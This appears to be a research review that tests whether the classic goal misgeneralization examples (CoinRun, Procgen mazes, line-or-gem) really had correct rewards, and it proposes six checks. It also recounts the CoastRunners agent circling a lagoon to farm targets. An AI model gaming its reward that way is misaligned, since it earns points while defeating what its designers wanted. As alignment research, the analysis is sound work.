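# Were the Rewards Really Correct? Checking the Standard Examples of Goal Misgeneralization

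## What is being checked, and how

Goal misgeneralization happens when an AI system that learned to do a task well in training keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something its designers did not want. Most of the standard examples are small agents that play simple video games. In the best-known example, from a game called CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, and the trained agent mostly ran past coins that were anywhere else.

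Rewarding a system for the wrong thing is the familiar way to give it the wrong goal. Writers on AI safety cite these examples to support the claim that a system can also end up with the wrong goal when its designers rewarded it for exactly the right thing. If so, better rewards alone will not make a system safe. That is a big conclusion to draw from a handful of games, and they support it only if their rewards really were right. Checking this takes some work, partly because people use "reward" loosely to mean the formula that hands out points, the way training adds the points up, or sometimes even the choice of levels on which the agent practised.

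### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most of the examples come from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. An agent acts in an environment. At each step the environment is in some state, which might include the positions of the agent, walls and enemies. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a formula called the reward function assigns a number, the reward, to what just happened. An episode is one run of this process from start to finish. It ends when a set condition is met, such as the agent dying, reaching its target or running out of time. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, which is a neural network in the game-playing agents discussed here. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a paper on the dangers of AI agents, describes training as a search for a policy that maximises the reward the agent can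 expect.

Rewards that lie further in the future count for less. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write the quantity that training tries to maximise as the expected value of

R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γ·R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²·R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

Here R is the reward function, s₀, s₁, s₂ are the successive states and a₀, a₁, a₂ the actions. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the whole sum is the return. A reward of 10 that is a hundred steps away is worth about 9.05 now if γ is 0.999, but less than 0.001 if γ is 0.9. Two agents with the same reward function but different discount factors can therefore have very different reasons to walk those hundred steps.

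The reward function shapes the network only through the situations the agent encounters during training, so the reward it would have given in any other situation has no effect. The training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, and the network carries what it learned into new situations. After training, the policy usually runs without any reward, and the experimenters compute its test score for their own information.

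### The claim and its two definitions

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues describe their experiments as the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They write that it "may lead to failure even if the reward function is perfectly specified". In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper from the AI laboratory DeepMind, Shah, Varma and colleagues write that "even if the specification is correct, the system may coherently pursue an unintended goal". Four of the DeepMind researchers, including Shah and Krakovna, then put the claim in the title of a blog post, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (2022).

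These statements make slightly different claims. A perfectly specified reward function gives the right reward in every situation, including those nobody has encountered yet. Elsewhere in their paper, Shah and colleagues describe a model that goes wrong "despite receiving correct feedback during training". This is a weaker condition, because it requires only that the rewards were right in the situations that training included. A reward function can easily meet that condition and give wrong rewards elsewhere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* still uses the stronger wording, repeating that the failure can occur when designers specify the goal perfectly, with CoinRun as the example.

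The definitions differ too. Langosco and colleagues consider an agent trained to maximise a reward function R, whose environment then changes. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent now gets low reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward function R′. Their formal version compares how well a goal-directed model and an undirected model explain the agent's movements. The agent is misgeneralizing under this definition if the goal-directed model explains them better and the reward is low.

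In this definition, Langosco and colleagues call R, the reward function used in training, the "intended objective". This stipulation rules out any mismatch between the reward function and the designers' intention, because it treats the two as the same thing. That is harmless in a definition, but it is not evidence that the rewards in any particular experiment were what the designers wanted.

Shah and colleagues drop the restriction to reinforcement learning, so their definition also covers language models and image classifiers. They call a system's behaviour in some setting "consistent with" a goal if it can be seen as performing that task well. The system does not have to represent a goal internally or want anything. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system's behaviour in the test setting is consistent with some other goal but not with the intended one, even though the system has the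 capabilities that the intended goal requires.

Shah and colleagues added that last condition, which changes how some failures are classified. Suppose a warehouse robot earns one point for touching a parcel, and the parcel stood at the loading dock throughout training. Someone then moves the parcel to a shelf, and the robot drives smoothly to the dock and earns nothing. Both definitions class this as goal misgeneralization, provided that the robot could have gone to the shelf. Now suppose that someone has also switched off the lights. The robot can still find the dock, which has a lamp over it, but its camera cannot make out a parcel in the dark. The definition of Langosco and colleagues still classes this as goal misgeneralization, because the robot acts capably towards the wrong place and scores zero. The definition of Shah and colleagues classes it as a capability failure, because the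 robot could not have reached the parcel whatever its goal.

The stricter definition seems better for this purpose. If an agent could not do what its designers wanted, what it did instead is poor evidence about its goal. But the stricter definition is harder to apply. Shah and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. They call this definition provisional and set no threshold for how much tuning counts as a little.

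### Correct feedback that leaves the goal open

Shah and colleagues argue that correct feedback can produce a wrong goal because the feedback is underspecified, meaning that several goals fit it equally well. While the parcel stands at the dock, "go to the parcel" and "go to the dock" earn the same points in every episode, so further training in that warehouse will not separate them. Langosco and colleagues compare this with a known problem in inferring a person's reward function from their behavior. If the person never faces a choice on which two candidate functions disagree, the observer cannot tell which is right.

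Goal misgeneralization requires a proxy goal of this kind. According to Langosco and colleagues, it also requires training varied enough to produce real skills, since an agent that has only memorised a sequence of moves will not perform competently in a new setting. Even when both conditions are met, the agent might still learn the intended goal. Which goal it learns depends on its inductive biases, the built-in tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn the proxy when it is simpler to represent than the intended goal or comes with more frequent reward.

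Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the idea precisely in terms of levels, which are particular layouts of the game. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. Training on such a level never penalizes optimizing for the proxy. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount.

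Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that a few distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose that returns always lie between 0 and 1, and that the parcel stands away from the dock in one training level out of a hundred. A robot that always drives to the dock loses at most one point in that level, so at most 0.01 on average. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can produce this robot. They prove that, in general, when the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the margin by which training may miss the optimum, some policy within that margin pursues the proxy goal in deployment and does badly there on the true goal. The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not how often training finds it. That depends on inductive bias, which they leave out of their model.

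### High score or low score

Langosco and colleagues give the sharpest test in either 2022 paper in a footnote. The test is to score the unwanted behaviour with the reward function that trained the agent. The score will be high if the reward function was misspecified and low if the agent misgeneralized its goal.

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained to play CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the others. The game gives its points for hitting targets along the route, however, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the race well enough. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other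 boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The reward function gave this behaviour a high score, and the behaviour appeared without any move to a new setting.

The warehouse robot at the empty dock gets the opposite result. The formula used to train it gives a point for touching a parcel. The robot touches none and scores zero, so the formula does not reward the failure.

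A forum post, *Outer vs inner misalignment*, uses the same test to classify all the ways a trained policy may behave in a new setting. Incompetent behaviour is a capability failure, and competent behaviour that the designers want is a success. Competent behaviour that they do not want is reward misspecification if the original reward function scores it high and goal misgeneralization if the function scores it low. The author warns that the test assumes one can apply the original reward function in the new environment. That works when the new environment is similar to the original. When they are very different, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the function, and the distinction between the two diagnoses becomes less clear.

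A "low" score also needs a point of comparison, because in harder settings a poor score may be the best anyone could get. Abdel Sadek and colleagues account for this by using expected regret, which is the return of the best possible policy in a level minus the return of the policy under examination. A score is low here if the regret is large.

A more awkward problem is that two identical robots with identical histories can get different diagnoses, depending on what somebody wrote down about situations that training never included. Suppose a second team trains an identical robot with a different formula, which gives one point for reaching the dock. The parcel stands at the dock in every training episode, so both formulas give the same points for the same driving and the two networks come out the same. When the parcel moves to the shelf, both robots drive to the dock. The first robot has misgeneralized,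 because its team's formula gives zero points for this. The second team's formula gives one point, so that team misspecified its reward.

The test still has some value, because the first team wrote down what it wanted and the second did not. But a low score is convincing only if the formula was written before anyone saw the behaviour and expresses what the designers wanted.

### Six checks

The low score also fails to establish the claim for two other reasons. The reward formula can be correct while the discount or the length of the episodes pushes the agent towards the unwanted behaviour. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also points out that the two failures can occur together, in a system that learned from an imperfect reward and then generalized badly. Six questions cover what needs to be checked.

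1. Does the reward formula score the intended outcome, and only that, in training and at test? CoastRunners fails here, since the points came from targets and the designers wanted a finished race. A formula may also be right in training and go wrong at test. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward in distinguishing levels, and they concede that real reward functions may be misspecified in exactly those corner cases.

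2. Does the behaviour score low at test under the same formula, compared with what a good policy would score there?

3. Do the discount, the episode length, the ending rule or an auxiliary loss make the unwanted behaviour pay? If episodes are short, an action that pays off late is worth nothing. If the episode ends when the agent touches its first parcel, the agent never finds out what a second one would bring. An auxiliary loss is an extra training target, added to the reward, that shapes what the network represents, and it can make some features of the scene much easier to act on than others. The discount can be a strong influence or a negligible one: at the value of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used, a delay of a hundred steps costs a little under a tenth of the reward.

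4. Did training contain distinguishing situations, and how many? The theorem about rare levels is the reason for the second half of the question.

5. Who fixed the intended goal, and when? An agent that has only ever collected red balls may one day have to choose between a red cube and a blue ball. Either choice continues its training equally well. If the experimenters decide afterwards which of the two they had meant, the "wrong" goal is only a label.

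6. Could the agent have achieved the intended goal at test? It must be able to perceive what matters, have the skills and have enough time.

A case fully supports the claim if the reward formula is sound, the test score is low, the other training settings did not favour the unwanted behaviour, the designers had settled on the goal beforehand, and the agent could have done what they wanted. Almost every example will do badly on a separate question, whether training included enough distinguishing situations, because goal misgeneralization more or less requires that they were missing or rare. People disagree about whether this lack is the designers' error in specifying the task.

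Some say that it is, because they count the training environment as part of the specification. The fullest case for this view is another forum post, *“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. (Outer alignment is the fit between what training optimises and what the designers want; inner alignment is the fit between what training optimises and what the trained system pursues.) The post argues that training maximises an average over the training environment. If a policy reaches that maximum and still misbehaves later, the designers put the maximum in the wrong place when they chose the formula and the environment. If the policy falls short of the maximum, the optimiser failed. On this view, the robot's designers misspecified its task when they placed every parcel at the dock. A critic in the comments objected that no training environment ever matches the world,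 so in practice every failure after deployment would count as a failure of specification. The author replied that an exact match is unnecessary, since a method can be robust to the changes that matter. In a later update, the author granted that the critics' definitions were reasonable and restated the argument with generalization error as a separate component. A third post, *on the confusion between inner and outer misalignment*, recommends stating explicitly how one divides responsibility between the reward function and the training process.

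That advice is sound, because the two sides disagree about almost no facts. They can agree on the reward formula and on which levels the agent saw, and still disagree about whether to call the result a misspecification. Each case below therefore has separate verdicts on the reward and the environment, and covers only the checks on which the case is in doubt.

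## CoinRun: the coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a two-dimensional platform game that OpenAI researchers built to measure how well a trained agent copes with levels it has never seen. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it. The agent's character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles, some of which move, to reach a single coin at the far right. A program builds each level from a number, so researchers can generate as many levels as they like. An episode ends when the agent touches the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps.

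A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) included a harder version of CoinRun in Procgen, a collection of 16 games with computer-generated levels. Langosco and colleagues used this version. Their agent got 10 points for touching the coin and 0 for everything else, with a discount factor of 0.999. They trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. In every training level, the coin was beside the wall at the right-hand end. For the test, they moved the coin to a random place the agent could reach.

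### Two formulas that pay the same

The agent trained on a formula that rewards reaching the coin. The proxy goal, reaching the end of the level, can also be written as a formula.

- Coin formula: 10 if the agent touches the coin in this step, otherwise 0.
- End formula: 10 if the agent reaches the spot beside the right-hand wall in this step, otherwise 0.

In a training level the coin stands at the end, so the agent reaches both at the same moment or reaches neither. For any policy, both formulas give a return of 10 × 0.999ᵗ if the agent arrives after t steps, and 0 if it dies or runs out of time. If Langosco and colleagues had trained with the end formula instead, the training algorithm would have received the same numbers and produced the same network.

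The formulas give different results only when the coin moves. Suppose a level is 200 steps long and, in the test version, the coin is 80 steps from the start.

| Level and behaviour | Coin formula | End formula |
|---|---|---|
| Training level, agent runs to the end | 8.19 | 8.19 |
| Test level, agent misses the coin and runs to the end | 0 | 8.19 |
| Test level, agent goes to the coin | 9.23 | 0 |

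(The zero in the bottom row is there because touching the coin ends the episode.)

An agent that runs past the coin therefore scores nothing under the formula that trained it, which is the pattern that separates goal misgeneralization from a misspecified reward. CoinRun's reward was correct in training and at test, and nothing else in the training objective favored skipping the coin. Cobbe and colleagues chose a discount factor of 0.999 for the original game because a very good agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. Over that range, the coin is worth between 9.5 and 6.1 points at the start of the episode, so the discount favors finishing quickly. But a 20-step detour reduces the coin's value by only 2 percent, while an agent that misses the coin loses all of it. PPO also adds a small bonus for keeping the choice of actions somewhat random, but this bonus has nothing to do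 with coins or walls.

It is less clear why the agent learned to run right when going for the coin would have scored just as well. A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, conjectures that training favours the simpler goal because a network needs fewer parameters to encode it. The post reports no experiments, and a commenter suspected that the order in which an agent learns things matters more. The reason may simply be that the agent needs a rule for getting to the right anyway. It sees a small image centred on its character, so in a long level the coin is off the screen most of the time. Once the coin comes into view, following that rule for a few more steps is enough to collect it.

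### How often the agent gets the coin anyway

Langosco and colleagues report that at test the agent generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. It still often picked up the coin by accident, because many randomly placed coins lie more or less in the path of an agent running right.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of them. They also wrote a policy that ignores the screen and picks at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. This policy got the coin in 55.50 percent of levels. With so many levels, chance would shift these scores by only a few tenths of a point, so the gap of 3.63 points is probably real. But the agent need not be seeking coins to score higher. It has learned to avoid the monsters and lava that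 the random policy runs into, so it survives to reach more coins by accident. Armstrong and colleagues think this explanation is plausible.

A score of about half is also close to the floor for this game. Cobbe and colleagues estimated the floor for each Procgen game by training a policy that couldn't see the screen. In CoinRun, with the coin in its usual place at the end, this policy scored 5 out of 10, so 59 percent is a low score. In the original, somewhat easier version of the game, one of the networks tested by Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues solved about 98 percent of unseen levels when it had enough levels to train on.

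The random policy is a poor stand-in for a skilled agent that ignores coins. Langosco and colleagues used a better baseline by estimating how often an agent would miss the coin if it played as usual but treated the coin as invisible. Their actual agent, trained only on levels with the coin at the end, missed the coin slightly less often than this estimate. That could mean that the agent had a weak tendency to move toward the coin when it was visible.

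Another possible explanation is how they counted failures. A run counted as goal misgeneralization if the agent missed the coin and then reached the end of the level. If an unfamiliar sight, such as a coin on a ledge halfway through, made the agent die or get stuck more often, the count would also fall, even if the agent got no more coins. They counted deaths and stuck agents separately, but on the training levels, so those figures do not confirm or rule out this explanation.

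Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing rewards directly. They replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm and ten random seeds (ten separately trained networks), picked the best version of each network and ran 1,000 test episodes. They then repeated the test with an invisible coin. The agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, so the coin attracted it little or not at all. The coin may have weakly attracted the agent of Langosco and colleagues. Neither result would change the diagnosis much, because an agent that occasionally swerves towards a coin is still mostly doing something else.

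The different baselines also explain why the published numbers differ so much. One team counted coins in all runs, including those where the agent died, while the other counted runs in which the agent survived but missed the coin, so subtracting one figure from the other is not meaningful. Armstrong and colleagues note the discrepancy in a footnote and report that an author of the earlier paper confirmed the difference in baseline and considered their scoring reasonable.

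On *coinrun videos*, a web page that Shah and colleagues made for their paper, the agent dodges monsters and obstacles, reaches the end and stays there until the episode times out with no reward. Armstrong and colleagues show their agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The jumping is weaker evidence than it looks, because during training the episode always ended when the agent reached the wall, so it had never had to act after that point. Runs in which the agent passes a coin it could easily have touched are more informative.

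In a 2021 online discussion of the first version of these experiments, members of the team reported testing a published network that other researchers had trained on the ordinary game. It also ignored the coin unless it ran into it.

### Two outputs with two different targets

PPO is an actor-critic method, so it trains a network with two outputs. The actor is the policy and chooses the next action. The critic estimates the return the agent can still expect from its current position, and training uses this estimate to determine whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. The critic doesn't choose actions, so removing it after training would not change how the agent plays.

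Langosco and colleagues checked what the critic had learned from the training levels. They took 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin, and averaged the critic's estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

The images from the end of the level matter most. If there is no coin there, the agent can earn nothing more by staying, so a critic that had learned that points come from the coin would give a much lower estimate for that image than for the same scene with a coin. Results from the middle of a level are harder to interpret. The critic estimates what this particular policy will earn, and this policy often runs past coins, so a low estimate beside a coin might be accurate. The researchers also mapped the pixels that most affected the critic's estimate.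 The end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, although they grant that the coin may still have had some influence.

The critic responds to the wall. To test whether the actor does too, the team made the end wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there, or gone through and come back. In all 114 runs where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through. In a typical run, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin would have been in training.

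"Keep moving right" therefore describes what the actor learned better than "reach the end of the level", which credits it with slightly too much. Moving right is a rather minimal goal, but both definitions of goal misgeneralization require little, and an agent that jumps over pits and times its moves to avoid monsters in order to keep moving right satisfies them.

The split between actor and critic also matters for efforts to prevent misgeneralization by getting the value estimates right. The two learned from the same correct rewards, on the same levels, through the same image-processing layers, yet ended up with different targets. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could therefore misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true values.

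### Repairs that left the formula alone

In the two most informative repairs, the experimenters changed only the coins' positions. This suggests that the reward formula was not at fault, since we would expect fixing a faulty formula to involve changing it.

Langosco and colleagues trained several agents, varying the share of training levels that had a randomly placed coin. With random coins in just 2 percent of the levels, the agents were already much better at going for the coin, and larger shares helped more. In the 2021 discussion, a reader remarked that the 2 percent share had cut failures to about a third. He also noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as random coins became more common, and guessed that some of them had learned that they needed to do more than run right but were not yet good at it.

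It is surprising that so few levels were enough. An agent that only runs right still gets more than half of the moved coins, if the figure from Armstrong and colleagues carries over. Ignoring the coin therefore loses it about 40 percent of the reward on 2 percent of the levels, which is less than 1 percent of its total. Training could easily have left such a small loss in place. That it mostly did not suggests that going for the coin was easy to learn once it paid at all. (Agents in mazes turned out to be more stubborn.)

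Shah and colleagues changed the levels differently. They placed the training coins at random in the last 20 percent of the level, in increments of 10 percent, so a coin could be at the very end or slightly before it. In testing, they put coins anywhere in the level, and the agent went for them even in parts where it had never seen a coin during training. The small variation in the coin's position during training was enough to break its link with the wall.

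In both repairs, the agent still got points only for touching the coin. While the coin stayed at the end, no better reward formula could have fixed the problem, because any formula that gives 10 points for the coin in those levels and nothing otherwise produces the same training, whatever rewards it would give elsewhere. The levels didn't distinguish between getting the coin and moving right, and the learning tendencies of the network and the algorithm led the agent to move right.

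Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without new rewards, using a method called ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"). An agent first trained on ordinary levels, with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without rewards, and stored the images from the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded scenes from training and produced two guesses about what the reward had been for. One guess corresponded to getting to the right and the other to getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at one picture for each. The agent then practised for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen guess in place of a reward.

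The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of 50,000 test levels, 12.57 points more than the standard agent. A "prudent" version, which aimed for the average of the two guesses without being told which was right, got 65.42 percent. Armstrong and colleagues describe the main result as a more than fourfold improvement, but they get this figure by comparing how far each agent beat the random policy (16.20 points against 3.63), which makes the gain sound bigger than it is.

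ACE is proprietary, and two of the paper's five authors, including Armstrong, worked at Aligned AI, the company behind it. Their result should count for less than the other two until someone outside the company reproduces it. It still fits the same diagnosis, because the training rewards were enough to suggest both goals, and the better agent needed one more piece of information, which a person supplied by pointing at a picture. The paper's claim to have solved the problem without new reward information is true only if that person's choice doesn't count as reward information.

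### Could the agent have gone for the coin?

There are reasons to doubt that the agent was able to do better, because the test was harder than the game it had learned.

The agent in Langosco and colleagues' experiment had no memory and chose each action from the current image alone, so once a coin had scrolled off the screen, the agent could not know it had been there. It also could not see its own speed, which makes it difficult to land a jump on a coin. The original game showed the character's speed with two small squares in the corner of the image, but the Procgen version leaves them out, which Cobbe and colleagues say makes the game significantly harder.

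CoinRun's designers seem to have thought that agents need extra help to find a target in an unknown place. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues also built a variant called CoinRun-Platforms, with several coins scattered across larger levels, and gave its agents a memory because they need one to explore well. In Jumper, another Procgen game, a rabbit has to find a carrot that can be above or below it, and a compass on the screen shows the carrot's direction and distance. Ordinary CoinRun needs neither a memory nor a compass, because the agent always has to go right. Langosco and colleagues took an agent built for this simple game and tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. Some of its misses are therefore not evidence about its goal, since it may have noticed the coin too late, overshot and lost sight of it.

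But this cannot explain the whole result. An agent does not need a memory to touch a coin that is on the screen and within reach. Shah and colleagues' agent had a memory (an LSTM, a network component that carries information between steps) and failed in the same way. Most importantly, agents without a memory did much better after training with 2 percent random coins, and Shah and colleagues' agent succeeded after training with coins in the last fifth of the level. So both kinds of network can detect a coin and use it as a target.

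They do not show that the networks that failed could do so. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent trained with a fixed coin might not recognise the coin somewhere else. During training the coin and the wall always appeared together, so the network never had to learn what a coin looks like without the wall. In 2021, members of the team looked for signs of this inside the network that the other researchers had published. In the ordinary game, one of its internal features appeared to detect coins. When the coins were elsewhere, the team members could not find a feature that detected them regardless of the surroundings. They called these results somewhat inconclusive. A reply in the discussion pointed out that this network had learned the original game, with the speed squares in the corner, so the coin's position was not the only unfamiliar thing about the test images.

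If the network could not recognise a coin away from the wall, it is hard to say whether the agent had the wrong goal or failed to perceive the coin. There may be no fact of the matter, since nothing in training favoured representing coins as separate objects. One practical test, following Shah and colleagues' definition of a capability, is whether a little tuning is enough to make the agent collect moved coins. The ACE experiment is the closest thing to such a test. Its agent got noticeably better after training with moved coins for 100,000 steps, compared with the 200 million steps on which Armstrong and colleagues trained their standard agent. The comparison is not clean, because ACE uses the last two images, which contain information about movement that a single image does not. The agent also still missed many coins, with a score of 71.70 percent.

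The agent probably could have gone for many of the coins it passed. This would be easy to test directly: one could briefly train the original network on levels with moved coins and the real reward, and compare how quickly it improves with how quickly a network trained from scratch does.

### Who put the coin at the end?

The fixed coin was a normal feature of the game, although readers sometimes assume that the experimenters rigged the training levels to produce a failure. Cobbe and colleagues state in the 2018 paper that the coin appears at the far right. Their later Procgen paper lists what the level generator varies: the number and type of platform sections, the position of crates, and the position and type of obstacles. The coin is not on the list. Shah and colleagues also call the fixed coin the default. Both teams of experimenters had to modify the game to move it.

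This makes CoinRun a better example than one whose experimenters designed the training levels to mislead. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built the game to make agents generalize, and they write that they gave the level generator maximal freedom within basic design constraints. They still put the coin at the end of every level, and the agent came to depend on that. Langosco and colleagues chose the game because they knew about this feature, so their result doesn't measure how often such accidents happen, but it does show that one can happen in a benchmark built for diversity.

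The coin's default position also leaves the intended goal unclear. In the 2018 paper, the goal of each level is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a web page about the same work, uses the same words. The Procgen paper gives the goal as "to collect the coin at the far right of the level". These descriptions all mention both the coin and the end, but none covers a level where the two are in different places. The designers didn't need to choose between them, because the coin was always at the end. Langosco and colleagues decided that an agent should follow the coin when it moved.

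The coin is the natural reading of what CoinRun's designers wanted, although they never wrote down what should happen if it moved. The game rewards the agent for touching the coin, and did so years before anyone moved it. The designers also knew how to reward an agent for reaching a place, since in Leaper, a Procgen game modelled on Frogger, the player earns its reward by crossing a finish line. When they scattered the coins in CoinRun-Platforms, they rewarded the agent for collecting them, not for reaching the end. For CoinRun, this evidence weakens the argument a sceptic could make that the "wrong" goal is only a label somebody attached later.

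CoinRun's original designers wanted an agent that could finish new levels of the same kind, and their training levels worked very well for that purpose. The levels were inadequate only for an agent that had to find coins anywhere, which was a task another team set later. Someone who counts the training levels as part of the specification will still say that the designers specified the task badly, but that criticism applies only to the later task.

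## Three mazes: cheese in the corner, line or gem, and mixed training levels

In Procgen's Maze game, the player is a mouse that has to walk through a maze to a piece of cheese. The game generates a new maze for every level, and the original version puts the cheese in a random spot, whereas CoinRun's original version doesn't randomize where the coin goes. So it was already clear, before anyone used Maze to study goal misgeneralization, that the mouse should go to the cheese even when it is somewhere unusual.

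### The mouse that goes to the corner

Following a suggestion by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the top right corner of every training maze, instead of in random places, and rewarded the agent for reaching it. At test, they placed the cheese randomly again. The agent ignored it and went to the top right corner.

The reward formula was right in both settings. It rewarded the mouse for reaching the cheese wherever the cheese was, and gave nothing for standing in an empty corner. CoinRun's fixed coin came with the game, whereas here the experimenters deliberately narrowed the training levels to see whether the failure would appear. The maze is therefore poor evidence of how often designers make this mistake by accident, but it is still good evidence that the mechanism exists.

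The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner, increasing the region's size from 1 to 16 across training runs. Agents trained with larger regions did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But agents still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

The result is surprising because the corner stops being a perfect proxy for the cheese once the cheese can appear in more than one cell. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be in any of nine cells near the corner. A mouse that walks to the corner cell and waits there gets the cheese in one maze out of nine, plus any mazes where it steps on the cheese along the way. This mouse therefore earns little reward during training. So the result can't be explained by going to the corner and going to the cheese always earning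 the same reward.

The sceptic can reasonably reply, though, that the simple proxy had become imperfect but a slightly more complicated one still worked perfectly in training: heading for the top right region and picking up whatever cheese is there. This rule earns full reward in every training maze and fails only when the cheese lies outside that region. Any agent that did well in training must have learned something like it.

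The experiment does show that a little variety may not be enough. In CoinRun, Shah and colleagues only had to move the coin around within the last fifth of the level for their agent to go for coins everywhere. The mouse needed much more variety. It is unclear why the two games differ so much.

The test scores also don't show whether the cheese still attracted the mouse at all. A mouse on its way to the corner will sometimes run over the cheese by accident, and Langosco and colleagues report no invisible-cheese baseline, like the one they used for CoinRun, to measure how often this happens. Looking inside the network is more direct. Brown and Young (2026) report in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that Mini and colleagues did this in 2023 and discovered "motivational-circuits" in a maze-solving agent. One could look for a leftover attraction to cheese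 in such circuits, but their existence does not by itself show that there was one.

Langosco and colleagues also modelled a test of their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on the corner-seeking mouse. They scripted several kinds of path through a 20 by 20 grid. Some paths imitated the mouse by taking the shortest route to the place where the goal used to be. Others wandered at random until they crossed a memorised route. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a goal-directed agent had produced the corner-style paths, and about 0.07 for the wandering ones. The definition can therefore distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, at least on a small grid where every candidate goal is a single square. Because the paths came from scripts and not from trained agents, the test does not confirm that the trained mouse agent satisfies the definition.

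### Line or gem

In another version of the maze, Langosco and colleagues made the agent choose between colour and shape. During training the target was a yellow diagonal line at a random spot. At test the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), excluding times when it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner.

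Whether this strong preference is a mistake depends on what the agent was supposed to do, which nothing in the training determines. "Touch a line", "touch something yellow" and "touch the object in the maze" all describe the training reward equally well. Touching the gem earns no reward under "touch a line" and full reward under the other two rules.

Langosco and colleagues are careful in one place to call the result goal misgeneralization "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". Elsewhere they go further and cite the experiment as showing that training with the correct reward function does not guarantee correct generalization. But "correct" has no meaning here until somebody has chosen between shape and colour, so the case fails the check on intention.

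Abdel Sadek and colleagues later described this experiment with the shapes swapped, so that the agent trains on a yellow gem and is tested with a red gem and a yellow line. They add that the gem was rewarded because of its shape, so the agent should have gone for the red gem. In both accounts, the agent followed the colour. But in either version, every rewarded object had the same colour and the same shape. "Because of its shape" describes the experimenters' decision, which made no difference to any reward the agent received.

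For the result to count, the experimenters would need to write down, before training, a reward rule that covers the test mazes, such as one point for any diagonal line of any colour and none for a gem. They would also need, before training, a reason for the rule that does not depend on what the agent ends up doing. A game description saying that lines are exits and colours are decoration would be enough. They should also plan a test in mazes that contain only a red line. If the agent wandered about in those mazes, it might not recognise a red line as a target, and its choice of the gem would be little evidence of its goal.

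Even if the designers had fixed a rule beforehand, the case would be weak. As with the two warehouse teams, the same behaviour would count as an 89 percent success rate under the opposite rule. The experiment would show that the agent's built-in tendencies happened to conflict with the designers' choice, not that the agent had missed anything in its training.

These tendencies vary. Brown and Young trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then recorded which of two objects each agent reached first in new mazes. They used 12 training objects (three colours, four shapes) and 276 test pairs, with 100 episodes for each pair. In contrast to the gem result, shape on the whole guided their agents more strongly than colour, though this depended on the training object. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to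 red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, also the colour of the maze walls, had the least influence.

So the 89 percent does not establish that neural networks generally prefer colour. The two studies used different networks and images, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so some of their individual comparisons may be due to chance. Their way of describing the results seems better suited to the line and the gem. They ask what an agent will prefer in a situation its training left open, without needing to call either preference wrong.

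Brown and Young also trained agents in two stages, with a new target in the second. The agents remained somewhat attracted to features of the first target, even when those features were irrelevant in the second stage. If both targets shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agents came to value that feature more and developed a weaker preference for the second target's new features. An agent's goal can therefore depend on rewards from earlier stages of training as well as the latest one, so checking whether "the reward" was correct requires checking every stage.

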